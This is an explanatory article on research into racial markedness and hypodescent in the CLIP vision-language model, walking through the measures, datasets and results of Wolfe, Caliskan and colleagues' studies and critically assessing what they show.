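# Markedness and racial associations in CLIP embedding spaces

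## What is a CLIP embedding, and what does it mean for a group to be "marked"?

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a machine-learning model that OpenAI released in 2021. It turns an image or a piece of text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Image and text embeddings share one space, so a program can measure how well a sentence fits a picture. Developers use CLIP to search, sort and label images, and to guide image generators. CLIP learned from captions that people had put on the web, so researchers soon began to check it for the habits and prejudices of the people who wrote them.

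Robert Wolfe and Aylin Caliskan published three papers on race in CLIP in 2022. *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* found that CLIP often matches White faces with the plain word "person" while matching other faces with a text that names their race. *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, written with Mahzarin Banaji, looked at how CLIP labels faces of mixed ancestry and concluded that White is the model's default race. *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI* found that CLIP and two related models associate American identity with being White. Readers need to know how CLIP compares a face with a sentence, what linguists mean by "marked", how the researchers measured association, and whose faces they used to judge these results.

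### How CLIP learns to match pictures and captions

One can picture an embedding as an arrow. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. A value of 1 means they point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. To compute it, one multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths.

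*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI built CLIP. The model has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. *Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) explains that these stay separate until a final step projects their outputs into the shared space, and that the only text representation projected is that of the whole caption. CLIP therefore gives "a photo of a Black person" a single embedding rather than checking the words "Black" and "person" against the picture separately.

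To train CLIP, OpenAI collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The team searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 terms and took up to 20,000 pairs per term. The list of terms started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. OpenAI has not released the dataset.

Training used batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. For each batch, the program computed the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, which gave about a billion numbers, only 32,768 of them for true pairs. It then adjusted both encoders to raise the similarities of the true pairs and lower the rest. The task is like a multiple-choice test in which each image must be matched to its caption among 32,768 candidates, and each caption to its image.

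This objective rewards anything that helps the model match an image with its caption, whether or not the caption is accurate or complete. If people caption one photograph "a woman on a bench" and another "an Asian woman on a bench", a model that reproduces this difference will do better in training than one that ignores it.

### How CLIP labels a face

The trained model can sort images into categories it was not trained to classify. This is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one text for each possible label, CLIP embeds the texts and the image, and the image gets the label whose text has the highest cosine similarity to it. Radford and colleagues recommend the template "A photo of a {label}." because single-word captions were rare in the training data. A full sentence can also help with words that have several senses. Their example is "boxer", which could mean a dog or an athlete.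 Some race labels are also ambiguous. "Indian" can refer to India or to Indigenous Americans, and the sentence is the text encoder's only context.

Here is how two photographs might fare against three texts. All the numbers are invented.

| Text | Photo 1: similarity | Photo 1: probability | Photo 2: similarity | Photo 2: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a person" | 0.262 | 62% | 0.258 | 9% |
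| "a photo of a White person" | 0.255 | 31% | 0.246 | 3% |
| "a photo of an East Asian person" | 0.240 | 7% | 0.281 | 88% |

To get the probabilities, we multiply each similarity by a scaling factor (100 here, the maximum that the OpenAI team allowed), raise *e* to the result, and divide by the sum of these values across all the labels for that photograph. The most probable label for photo 1 is the person label, which doesn't mention race, while for photo 2 it is a race label.

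The winning label for photo 1 leads by only 0.007. Gaps this small are typical of the faces in these studies, whose similarities to the labels fall within a narrow range, and counting winning labels ignores the size of the gap. The result also depends on which texts are compared. CLIP has no way to reject all of them, and a fourth text might have scored higher than these three.

### Marked and unmarked

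The idea that some categories are named while others are left unstated comes from linguistics. Wolfe and Caliskan trace it to Nikolai Trubetzkoy, who studied pairs of speech sounds in which one sound has an extra feature, the mark, that the other lacks. Roman Jakobson extended the idea to meaning. In the usual example, the male animal gets the basic, unmarked form, "lion", and the female gets a special, marked form, "lioness".

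Linguists have disagreed about what makes a form marked. Joseph Greenberg explains it by frequency, so the common form is unmarked. Others appeal to difficulty, or to what seems natural to the speaker, and Willi Mayerthaler observed that unmarked forms tend to match the speaker's typical attributes. When the subject is people, these explanations can suggest different causes for the same pattern. If captions rarely contain the words "White person", the reason could be that most people in the photographs are White, or that writers regard being White as normal, or both.

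Linda Waugh extended the concept from words to social groups in 1982. In her account, a marginalised category such as homosexuality is marked, and heterosexuality is unmarked. Deborah Tannen later described the unmarked as carrying "the meaning that goes without saying". A newspaper follows this pattern if it writes "a gay novelist" but never "a straight novelist", even if nobody on its staff is hostile to gay people. Markedness differs from a stereotype because it concerns whether people mention a trait, whatever they think of it.

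To measure markedness in CLIP, Wolfe and Caliskan compared each face with the person label and with seven race labels, one for each group. If the face was more similar to the person label than to any of the race labels, the image counted as unmarked for race. A group's unmarked rate is the share of its images that are unmarked. The race label doesn't have to be correct for an image to count as marked, so a Latino face that CLIP matches with "Middle Eastern" is still marked.

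They also used a measure that needs no text. The self-similarity of a group is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of its images:

self-similarity(G) = sum of cos(i, j) over all ordered pairs of different images in G ÷ (n² − n)

where n is the number of images in the group. Their reasoning is that if CLIP gives weight to a shared trait, such as being over 70, then images of people with that trait should bunch together. This is plausible, but the inference is looser than the one from labels. Photographs can resemble each other in setting, clothing, lighting or camera angle, and any of these would raise the figure too.

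### The embedding association test

Neither measure can detect whether a group's faces lie near an idea such as pleasantness or belonging. The test used for that is adapted from psychology's Implicit Association Test, which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. In the original test, people sort words or pictures as fast as they can. Someone who links flowers with pleasant things will pair pleasant words with flowers faster than with insects, an example given in *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (2022). *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016; published in *Science* in 2017) replaced reaction times with similarities between word embeddings. Using a model trained only on text from the web, it reproduced the result for flowers and insects, as well as results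 on race and gender. Other researchers then extended the test to images, and CLIP's shared space allows the test to combine images and text.

The test takes two sets of targets, X and Y, and two sets of attributes, A and B. In one of the tests in Wolfe and Caliskan's study of American identity, X holds portraits of White people, Y holds portraits of Asian people, A holds eight words such as "we" and "ours", and B holds eight such as "they" and "theirs". Each portrait w first gets a score for how much closer it lies to A than to B:

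s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size d then compares the two sets of portraits:

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over X and Y together

A positive d means that White faces lean more towards the "we" words than Asian faces do. The single-target form drops the second comparison and tests one item w by itself:

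d = (average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B) ÷ standard deviation of cos(w, x) over A and B together

The founding studies use this form with faces and text in opposite roles. Wolfe and colleagues use a single face as the target and 25 unpleasant and 25 pleasant words as the attributes. The study of American identity uses a phrase as the target, such as "a photo of someone who is patriotic", and two groups of faces as the attributes.

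By the statistician Jacob Cohen's convention, a d of .2 is small, .5 is medium and .8 is large. However, d measures a difference relative to the spread of the scores, not its absolute size. In an invented example, a picture of a wrecked car has similarities of 0.24 and 0.22 with two unpleasant words, and 0.20 and 0.18 with two pleasant ones. The averages differ by 0.04, the standard deviation of the four numbers is about 0.026, and d is about 1.5. If the four numbers were ten times closer together, the averages would differ by only 0.004, but the standard deviation would shrink in proportion and d would still be about 1.5. A large d therefore shows that the difference is consistent, but not whether it is big enough to change what the model does with a picture.

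The choice of standard deviation also affects d. With the formulas above and groups of equal size, d stays between -2 and 2, because a wider gap between the groups also increases the overall spread. The portrait groups in the American-identity study are unequal in size, so Wolfe and Caliskan divided by a pooled standard deviation, which reflects only the spread within each group and doesn't limit d in this way. They note that this sometimes gives larger values than cutting the groups to equal size would.

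The sign gives only a relative comparison between the two groups. If White faces lean towards "we" relative to Asian faces, White faces may lie near "we", Asian faces may lie near "they", or both groups may lie nearer "they", with Asian faces closer to it.

Wolfe and colleagues checked the single-target form of the test against 900 pictures that volunteers had rated for pleasantness. CLIP's scores and the human ratings had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so the method works fairly well for pictures in general. That result covers only pleasantness and may not carry over to patriotism or belonging.

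A more basic worry is that the word lists are short. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) reports that simulated data with no bias can easily produce results similar to those in the literature on word embeddings. The attribute lists in two studies it examines have 11 to 25 words, and many studies include no neutral words for comparison. The CLIP studies use far more faces than earlier tests used names, which helps, but they still compare those faces with lists of 25 or 8 words, or with a single phrase.

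### Two sets of faces

FairFace is a collection of 108,501 faces, most of them from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) made it because existing collections consisted largely of White faces. They divided it fairly evenly among seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. The pictures are everyday photographs, and some of the faces are only 50 pixels across.

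A race label in FairFace records how a face looks to others, because nobody asked the people pictured what race they were. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged each face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo kept the label if at least two agreed. When all three differed, three more workers judged the face, and the researchers discarded the image if these did not agree either. They then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand the faces for which the model's prediction differed from the workers' label.

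To balance the collection, Kärkkäinen and Joo stopped taking pictures from the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces. Faces from the other groups therefore probably come more often from outside those regions, and may differ from the White faces in background, dress and style of photography as well as in race.

The University of Chicago's *Chicago Face Database* is much smaller and more uniform. Psychologists built it for research on how people perceive faces. The first version, from 2014, had 158 Black and White people, and a second in 2015 added 439 photographs and included Asian and Latino people, for a total of 597. Everyone faces the camera against a white background in the same grey T-shirt, and the studies of CLIP use only the portraits with a neutral expression. The volunteers stated their own race or ethnicity. All of them were recruited in the United States, so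 in the study of American identity, nothing about how the database was made supports a model treating some of them as foreign.

FairFace resembles the pictures that CLIP is used on in practice, but race in FairFace may correlate with many other visible differences. The Chicago portraits remove most of those differences, but they show only a few hundred Americans photographed in a studio.

### The founding studies and their models

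OpenAI trained CLIP in several sizes, and each trained version is called a checkpoint. All three founding studies used the checkpoint ViT-B/32. The name describes its image encoder, a Vision Transformer (ViT) of base size (B) that cuts pictures into square patches 32 pixels wide. Wolfe and Caliskan chose it because it was popular, making up more than 98% of CLIP downloads from Transformers, a widely used software library, in the month before 26 April 2022. Radford and colleagues took CLIP's best-known accuracy figures from a larger checkpoint, ViT-L/14@336px, which performed best.

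| Study | Models | Faces | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and Caliskan, on markedness | CLIP ViT-B/32 | FairFace (86,744 training images) | Unmarked rate, self-similarity |
| Wolfe and colleagues, on hypodescent | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Chicago Face Database, with computer-made blends of pairs of faces | Ranking of labels, correlation with the person label, single-target association test |
| Wolfe and Caliskan, on American identity | CLIP ViT-B/32, SLIP ViT-Base, BLIP ViT-Base | Chicago Face Database | Both forms of the association test, image ranking, captions, answers to questions, generated images |

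Hypodescent, in the second row, means assigning people of mixed ancestry to the lower-status parent group, also called the one-drop rule.

This work covers CLIP and two CLIP-style models, SLIP and BLIP, which people sometimes loosely call "three CLIP models". All three are trained to place matching images and captions close together in one space. SLIP is also trained to give similar embeddings to different views of the same image. BLIP can also write text, and Wolfe and Caliskan used separate BLIP checkpoints for embeddings, for captions and for answering questions. No founding study compared two sizes of CLIP itself.

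The three models also differ in their training data. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, BLIP on 129 million and SLIP on 15 million, so a difference in their results could come from the design, the amount of data or its content. When the models agree, their results are not fully independent evidence, because about 115 million of BLIP's pairs come from LAION-400M, a public collection whose makers used CLIP's similarity scores to decide which pairs to keep.

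## Does CLIP leave the race of White people unnamed?

CLIP leaves the race of White people unnamed about half the time. Wolfe and Caliskan found that the label "a photo of a person" scored higher than all seven race labels for 47.9% of White faces, but for no more than 16.8% of the faces in any other group. They also ran this comparison for gender and age, and measured how closely the images in each group resemble one another.

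### Three comparisons for every face

The study used the 86,744 images in FairFace's training set. Each image is labeled by race (seven groups), gender (two) and age (nine ranges, from 0–2 to over 70), which makes 126 combinations averaging about 690 images each. The groups differ in size, so Wolfe and Caliskan drew balanced samples, and they repeated the draw 10,000 times. Repetition keeps the results from depending on which photographs a single draw includes, but it doesn't correct for consistent differences between the groups' photographs, such as a typical background or camera angle.

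CLIP embedded every image, along with 19 texts: the person label, seven race labels, two gender labels and nine age labels. The race and gender labels are phrased like "a photo of a female person", and the age labels like "a photo of a person between 30 and 39 years old". For each image, the person label was compared separately with the race labels, the gender labels and the age labels. An image is unmarked for race, gender or age if the person label matches it better than every label in that category.

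Suppose a photograph shows a White woman in her forties. The similarities below are invented, but their size is realistic. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) found that CLIP's average similarity between faces and short descriptions of people was between about 0.22 and 0.24.

| Comparison | Person label | Best competing label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
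| Race | 0.236 | "a photo of a White person": 0.233 | Unmarked |
| Gender | 0.236 | "a photo of a female person": 0.241 | Marked |
| Age | 0.236 | "a photo of a person between 40 and 49 years old": 0.235 | Unmarked |

This photograph would raise the unmarked rate of White faces for race and lower the unmarked rate of female faces for gender.

The rates for race, gender and age are hard to compare because the person label is ranked against a different number of other texts each time. If every text were equally likely to rank first, the person label would do so one time in eight for race, one in three for gender and one in ten for age. These are only rough baselines, since real similarities aren't random, but by them an unmarked rate of 25% would be high for race and low for gender.

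### The results for race

| Group | Unmarked rate for race | Self-similarity |
|---|---|---|
| White | 47.9% | .573 |
| Middle Eastern | up to 16.8% | .594 |
| Latino | up to 5.0% | .589 |
| Black | up to 5.0% | .604 |
| East Asian | under 1.5% | .623 |
| Southeast Asian | under 1.5% | .623 |
| Indian | under 1.5% | .626 |

The White rate is nearly three times the Middle Eastern rate and more than thirty times the rates of the three lowest groups. White faces are therefore unmarked relative to other faces, but CLIP does not usually leave their race out, since a race label still came first for 52.1% of them.

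The study's abstract makes the contrast look sharper than it is. It compares the 47.9% for White people with "5.0% or less" for Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Latino people, but omits the 16.8% for Middle Eastern people, which complicates a simple division between White people and everyone else. Kärkkäinen and Joo list Middle Eastern as a subdivision of White when they compare datasets, and they note that faces in the two groups look similar. An intermediate rate for an intermediate group suggests that the effect is gradual.

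The person label probably doesn't win just because a face's race is hard to tell. If it won by default when no race label fit well, faces whose race is harder to classify would have higher unmarked rates. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a classifier on FairFace and tested it on photographs from Twitter, news media and protests. On average, it named the race of White faces correctly 93% of the time and that of Latino faces only 25% of the time. Difficulty would therefore predict a low unmarked rate for White faces and a high one for Latino faces, but the opposite happened. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the classifier is a different model from CLIP and saw different photographs.

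### The results for gender and age

In the gender comparison, the person label came first for 26.7% of male images and 15.2% of female images, both below the rough baseline of one in three. People seldom write "a male person" or "a female person" in a caption, so "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman" might have ranked above the person label even more often.

CLIP marks gender less often for men than for women, but it still ranked a gender label first for nearly three-quarters of the male images. Later papers tend to overstate the result. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of bias in image generators, describes CLIP as applying "person" to white and male faces while marking race or gender for others.

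The gender results also depend heavily on age. A gender label ranked first 91.5% of the time for women in their thirties, but only 60.8% of the time for women over 70. Among children aged 3 to 9, the unmarked rate was 59.0% for boys and 38.1% for girls. Among those aged 10 to 19, it fell to 31.1% for males and 13.3% for females. The gap between men and women narrowed for people in their fifties and sixties, then widened again after 70, to 51.1% for men and 39.2% for women.

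The pattern reverses in the age comparison. The person label came first for less than 1% of children under 10, 48.4% of people in their twenties, 57.9% of those in their thirties and 56.1% of those in their forties. The rate then dropped to 39.2% for people in their fifties and 6.7% for those over 70. It peaked at 54.3% for women in their thirties and at 62.2% for men in their forties. Among people in their fifties, 47.4% of men and 25.3% of women were unmarked for age. Men were generally unmarked more often than women, but among those aged 10 to 19 the rate was 20.7% for girls and young women and 12.3% for boys and young men.

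Wolfe and Caliskan point out that the people least likely to get a gender label are the most likely to get an age label. They infer that CLIP arranges its embeddings by the categories people use to describe similar pictures, rather than by fine visual detail. A caption might call someone a baby or a pensioner without mentioning gender.

For age, however, difficulty is a serious rival explanation. Kärkkäinen and Joo's classifier put 80% of children under 10 in the right age range, but only 43% of people aged 30 to 49. Recognizing a toddler is easier than telling whether someone is 38 or 41. When neither of two neighbouring age labels fits clearly better than the other, the person label may score higher than both. Difficulty could also explain why children so often go without a gender label, since the classifier's accuracy on gender was 83% for children under 10 and above 93% for every older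 group. It can't explain why people over 70 so often go without one, because the classifier was 97% accurate on gender for people over 50.

### White men and Black women

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" for how forms of discrimination overlap, as they do for Black women. With her work in mind, Wolfe and Caliskan compared Black women with White men to see whether the differences by race, gender and age compound.

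At least 40% of White men are unmarked for race in every age range, compared with fewer than 15% of Black women. Among people in their thirties, the rates are 46.6% and 5.7%. Both groups have their highest rates after 70, at 70.7% and 13.7%. White men are also more often unmarked for age than Black women in every range from the teens onwards, and the gap is widest in the fifties, when the rates are 60.8% and 20.2%.

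CLIP leaves White men without a gender label more often than Black women before age 50, especially in childhood, but less often from the 50–59 range onwards. Wolfe and Caliskan note that gender in these older age ranges is the only comparison between the two groups in which Black women are marked less often. This reversal does not fit easily with any account in which each disadvantage simply adds to the chance that a trait gets named.

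Wolfe and Caliskan conclude that the biases grow at the intersection of race, gender and age. For people in their fifties, the rate at which age goes unmarked differs by 22 percentage points between all men and all women, and by 41 points between White men and Black women, so race does seem to add to the gap. But we would also need the figures for White women and Black men to tell whether race and gender interact. The gaps by race and by gender might simply add up, or even partly overlap.

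### How alike are the images in each group?

If a group has three images whose pairs have similarities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.68, its self-similarity is the average, 0.61. The formula counts each pair in both directions, so it divides a total of 3.66 by 6.

In the table above, White faces are the least alike (.573) and Indian faces the most alike (.626). The order matches that of the unmarked rates, except that Latino and Middle Eastern faces swap places. Female images are more alike (.592) than male ones (.566). By age, similarity is .692 for children under 3, stays between .573 and .575 from 20 to 59, and rises to .623 after 70.

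The other gaps also widen with age. The difference between women and men grows from .036 in their forties to .071 after 70. The difference between White people and the group whose images are most alike, Southeast Asian people, grows from .046 to .085 over the same span. The difference between White men and Black women over 70 is .099.

The extremes among the 126 combinations are these:

| Most alike | Self-similarity | Least alike | Self-similarity |
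|---|---|---|---|
| Black boys, 0–2 | .767 | White men, 50–59 | .593 |
| Black boys, 3–9 | .759 | Black men, 20–29 | .600 |
| Southeast Asian women, over 70 | .757 | White men, 40–49 | .600 |
| East Asian girls, 0–2 | .751 | Black men, 30–39 | .603 |
| Indian girls, 0–2 | .751 | White men, 60–69 | .606 |

The ten groups whose images are most alike are all children under 10 or people over 70, and six of the ten are female. The ten least alike are all male: six are White, three Black and one Latino. Narrow groups tend to have higher self-similarity than broad ones, because people who share a race, a gender and an age range have more in common than people who share only one of these. White men in their fifties have the lowest self-similarity of the 126 groups (.593), but it is still higher than that of White people as a whole (.573). Self-similarities are therefore comparable only between equally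 narrow groups.

### Does high self-similarity mean attention to a shared trait?

Wolfe and Caliskan think CLIP does leave the race of White people unnamed. They draw on research by Gabriel Goh and colleagues, who found a unit in the upper layers of CLIP's image encoder that responds to a cartoon of Spider-Man, the written word "spider" and a photograph of someone in a Spider-Man costume. The unit seems to respond to a concept and not just a visual pattern. If embeddings are made of such concepts, images that share a trait could have more similar embeddings. The figures for people aged 10 to 19 lend this some support. Their appearance changes a great deal over those years, yet their images are more alike (.611) than those of people in their thirties (.574).

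Self-similarity scores are best read against the average for unrelated pictures, because CLIP's image embeddings crowd into a narrow part of the space whatever the pictures show. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used CLIP's image encoder and found an average similarity of 0.47 among 5,000 everyday photographs of all kinds. They found the same crowding even in untrained networks, including one where the average similarity between two images was 0.99. The self-similarity of White faces, .573, is about 0.10 above CLIP's average for unrelated pictures, while the figure for Indian faces is about 0.16 above it. This comparison is rough, since the two teams used different pictures and may have prepared them differently, but it suggests that the gap between races is substantial.

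A substantial gap could still come from the photographs, because Wolfe and Caliskan didn't control for background, pose, lighting or facial expression. Kärkkäinen and Joo offer FairFace in two versions, one cropped closely around the face and one with a wide margin, and Wolfe and Caliskan don't say which they used. Clothes and surroundings would have more influence in the version with the wide margin. Hausladen and colleagues changed one feature at a time in computer-generated faces and measured how each change affected the faces' similarity in CLIP to descriptions such as "friendly". Changes in smile had more effect than changes in age, and lighting had about as much effect as age. If people in one FairFace group smile more uniformly than people in another, the embeddings of their images may be more similar for that reason.

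*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) tried to separate the effect of faces from that of the rest of the picture. For images from two generators, it subtracted the average similarity between groups from the average similarity within each group. For images of people whom a classifier labelled Asian, the differences were 0.088 and 0.106 with CLIP embeddings, but only 0.065 and 0.083 with embeddings that represent the face alone. The study takes this as a sign that the images are alike in style rather than in their faces. Generated pictures may be more stereotyped than photographs from Flickr, so the size of the difference may not carry over to FairFace. The same method could still have been useful there, because self-similarity measures only how alike the images within a group are and can't show whether the group stands apart from others.

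That limitation helps explain the oddest result in the table of extremes. Black boys are at the top, but Black men in their twenties and thirties are near the bottom, and their images are less alike than those of White men of the same ages (.600 and .603, compared with .613 and .612). If low self-similarity meant that CLIP gives little weight to race, CLIP would give less weight to the race of young Black men than to that of young White men. That would conflict with the label test, in which a race label beat the person label for at least 95% of Black faces overall.

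The two results are compatible if a group can be both varied and distinct. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) found such a case in ArcFace, a face-recognition model. White faces were the most spread out in its embedding space. African faces were also fairly spread out but formed the most distinct cluster. Likewise, CLIP might place images of young Black men far from each other but still closer to a text that names their race than to the person label.

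The overall pattern could also come from how many White faces a model sees in training. ArcFace learns to tell individuals apart without captions, yet White faces are the most spread out there as well. A model trained on many White faces may get better at telling them apart, and so place them further from each other. Kärkkäinen and Joo suspected the same when another face-recognition model spread out the faces in a mostly White collection. Tian, Xie and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of training data in *Multidimensional Face Representation in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Reveals the Mechanism*. Their network had trained on more White faces than others, and it was best at identifying White people. When they retrained it on a set with more Asian faces, the advantage reversed. That test measured accuracy rather than spread, but the two are plausibly linked.

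People show a similar effect. *Revealing the neural representations underlying other-race face perception* used brain data to estimate how differently people represent pairs of faces. The estimated difference was larger between two faces of a participant's own race than between two faces of the other race, by 2.8% for East Asian participants and 1.4% for White participants.

On this account, high self-similarity means that CLIP is poor at telling members of a group apart. This would still be a bias, and perhaps a more harmful one than attention to race. Wolfe and Caliskan suggest studying whether rarity in the training data leads to high self-similarity, because they had found in earlier work on language models that rarer names are more self-similar. We can't determine from the self-similarity figures which account is right, so they only weakly support the claim that CLIP marks race. The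 label test is much better evidence because it compares the faces directly with texts about race.

### What the label test measures

Even so, the label test doesn't support Wolfe and Caliskan's suggestion that CLIP represents people who are White, male or between 20 and 59 as more central to the concept of "person". The test compares several texts with one face, so it doesn't measure which faces are closest to "a photo of a person". Suppose that an East Asian woman's face has a similarity of 0.245 to "a photo of a person" and 0.265 to "a photo of an East Asian person", while a White man's face has a similarity of 0.235 to "a photo of a person" and 0.230 to "a photo of a White person". She would count as marked and he wouldn't, even though her face is closer to "a photo of a person" than his is.

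A high unmarked rate doesn't mean that a group's photographs will come first in an image search for "a person", because the search ranks photographs by their similarity to one query. Hausladen and colleagues repeated the label test on other faces, using the same checkpoint as Wolfe and Caliskan. They also found that texts such as the person label were most similar to the faces of Asian women and least similar to those of Black men, even though Asian faces almost always matched a race label better than the person label.

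The result may also depend as much on the wording of the labels as on the faces. If "a photo of a White person" matches photographs poorly in general, perhaps because captions seldom contain these words, the person label will score higher for White faces because the main alternative scores low.

The test also doesn't measure accuracy. A model that gave every face the wrong race label would have an unmarked rate of zero for every group, so it would appear to treat all groups equally. CLIP's ranking can harm someone only if a program gives it these options and acts on the answer. Whether it is worse to have one's race named or left out depends on what the program is for.

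Wolfe and Caliskan acknowledge that they tested only one model and one form of prompt, and that other wordings or categories might change the results. They took the prompt from OpenAI's paper on CLIP and the categories from FairFace, so they at least didn't choose them to produce an effect. They also note that FairFace has few categories and that its race labels record how strangers saw a face. The reliance on strangers' judgments may matter less here, since people who caption photographs of strangers also have to go by appearance.

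## Does CLIP treat White as the default race, and how does it label mixed faces?

When Radford and colleagues at OpenAI used CLIP to label the race of faces in FairFace, it labeled only 58.3% of the White faces as White. Its accuracy for the other six groups combined was 91.3%. Wolfe and colleagues thought CLIP might have learned the rule of hypodescent, under which the child of a Black parent and a White parent counts as Black. To test this, they blended portraits of White people with portraits of Black, Asian and Latino people and checked how CLIP labeled the blends. They concluded that CLIP does follow the rule, that White is its default race, and that it links Black faces with unpleasantness.

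The two percentages are hard to compare because Radford and colleagues pooled the six other groups as "Non-White". They note that FairFace's own model used only two classes, White and Non-White. The 91.3% may therefore include Latino faces labelled "Middle Eastern", although Wolfe and colleagues read it as the share of faces that got their own group's label. If any of the six non-White labels counts as correct for a non-White face, choosing among the seven labels at random would be right for 86% of non-White faces and 14% of White ones.

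In the same tests, Radford and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on CLIP's image embeddings, without using text labels. It was right for 93.4% of the White faces and 92.8% of the others. The image embeddings therefore contain enough information to tell White faces from the rest, which suggests that the problem arises when CLIP uses text labels to classify faces.

### How people label mixed faces

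Hypodescent was once part of American law. *Evidence for Hypodescent and Racial Hierarchy* (Ho, Sidanius and colleagues, 2011) reports that some states classed a person as Black for having one-eighth Black ancestry, and others for having a single "drop". As late as 1985, a Louisiana court ruled that the great-great-great-great-granddaughter of a French planter and his Black mistress could not identify herself as White.

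Ho and colleagues ran five experiments to see whether people still think this way. In the first, 217 people read about a child with two White grandparents and either two Black or two Asian grandparents. They rated the child on a scale from 1 (completely Black or Asian) to 7 (completely White). The average rating was 3.82, on the minority side of 4, which meant "equally" both. In the next two experiments, participants saw family trees and quickly accepted or rejected racial labels for the descendants. They accepted the minority label more often than the White label for half-White descendants.

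For the last two experiments, the researchers made one Asian, one Black and one White face, each a composite of four men, and blended the White face with each of the other two. Participants watched one face turn gradually into another and stopped when they thought the person's race had changed. In the first version, 50 participants judged that a White face had become a minority face once it was 46.67% Black or Asian, but that a Black or Asian face had become White only once it was 65.20% White. In the second version, with 86 participants, these thresholds were 45.82% and 59.57%.

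People may stick with their first answer for a while, which could explain some of the difference between the two directions. But this inertia alone would put the two switching points at equal distances on either side of the middle. In the first version, people stopped seeing a face as White when it was still 53% White, and only started seeing one as White at 65%. Both points are on the White side of the middle, as hypodescent predicts.

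The second version also included a sorting task, in which participants had two seconds to classify each blend as White or minority. They classified the half-and-half faces as minority more often than as White. This task is the closest human counterpart to the CLIP experiment, because CLIP labels each image separately and its first answer can't influence later ones.

Ho and colleagues found a stronger effect for Black-White targets than for Asian-White ones, which matches the order of these groups' social status in the United States. They also found a stronger effect for men than for women, but only in the family-tree tasks; the blended faces were all male.

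Young, Sanchez and colleagues (2021), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Hypodescent Patterns*, found that people assign mixed-race targets to the lower-status group when the targets are male and when there are two labels to choose from, but tend not to when the targets are female or there are more than two labels. Chen et al. (2023) pooled 14 studies of 4,001 White Americans and found that, on average, they put too few ambiguous faces in the White category, whether they had two options, three options or a blank space to fill in.

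### How the researchers made the blends

Wolfe and colleagues paired each Asian, Black or Latino portrait in the Chicago Face Database with several randomly chosen portraits of White people of the same gender. This produced 1,000 pairs of women and 1,000 pairs of men for each of the Asian-White, Black-White and Latino-White combinations.

They made the blends with StyleGAN2-ADA, an image generator that represents each face as a list of numbers and can turn any such list into a picture. For each pair, the procedure went as follows:

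1. Find the list of numbers that makes the generator reproduce each portrait as closely as possible.
2. Subtract one list from the other and divide the difference into 20 equal steps.
3. Move from the first list to the second one step at a time, generating a picture at each point.

Each series has 21 pictures in steps of 5%, and the eleventh is an equal blend. Even the first and last pictures are the generator's reproductions rather than the original photographs. The six combinations have 21,000 pictures each, or 126,000 in total.

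These pictures come from fewer than 600 people. The same portrait appears in several series, and neighbouring pictures in a series are almost identical, so the pictures provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated pictures would. The study reports p-values as small as 10⁻⁹⁰ for its correlations, but these are valid only if each picture is an independent observation.

For each picture, the researchers compared two texts, such as "a photo of a Black person" and "a photo of a White person", and recorded which was closer to the picture in CLIP's embedding space. If CLIP follows hypodescent, the minority label should be closer for most of the half-and-half faces.

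### Which label wins at the midpoint?

The table gives the percentage of pictures for which the minority label won, at three points in the series.

| Series | 75% minority | 50% minority | 25% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian-White women | 98.6 | 89.1 | 52.7 |
| Latina-White women | 92.2 | 75.8 | 50.3 |
| Black-White women | 97.6 | 69.7 | 18.6 |
| Black-White men | 96.5 | 53.8 | 10.8 |
| Asian-White men | 84.4 | 47.2 | 11.1 |
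| Latino-White men | 77.4 | 45.2 | 19.9 |

CLIP strongly tends to assign the minority label to mixed-race faces of women. It labeled faces that were only a quarter Asian as Asian slightly more than half the time.

The results for men are close to an even split. Wolfe and colleagues count the Black-White men as a fourth case of hypodescent, but 53.8% of 1,000 series has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and the repeated portraits make the true margin wider. The percentage also changes quickly with the mix, falling to 42.5% when the Black share drops from 50% to 45%. If the decline between those points is steady, CLIP would assign the two labels equally often at about 48% Black. For Asian-White and Latino-White men, CLIP assigned the White label more often at the midpoint.

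CLIP's pattern differs from the one that psychologists Ho and colleagues found in people. The human effect was stronger for men, while CLIP's is stronger for women. The human effect was also stronger for Black-White targets than for Asian-White ones, but among women CLIP's is strongest for Asian-White faces and weakest for Black-White faces. If CLIP had simply learned the American racial hierarchy from its captions, we would expect the order among women to be closer to the human one.

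Wolfe and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the gender difference. One is that captions describe women's looks more often than men's, which could make CLIP more sensitive to visible signs of race in women. Radford and colleagues found, for instance, that CLIP attached labels such as "blonde" and "brown hair" to female members of Congress more often than to male ones. The other is that women of colour may be rare in the training data, so that their features stand out. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

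### Is "a White person" just "a person"?

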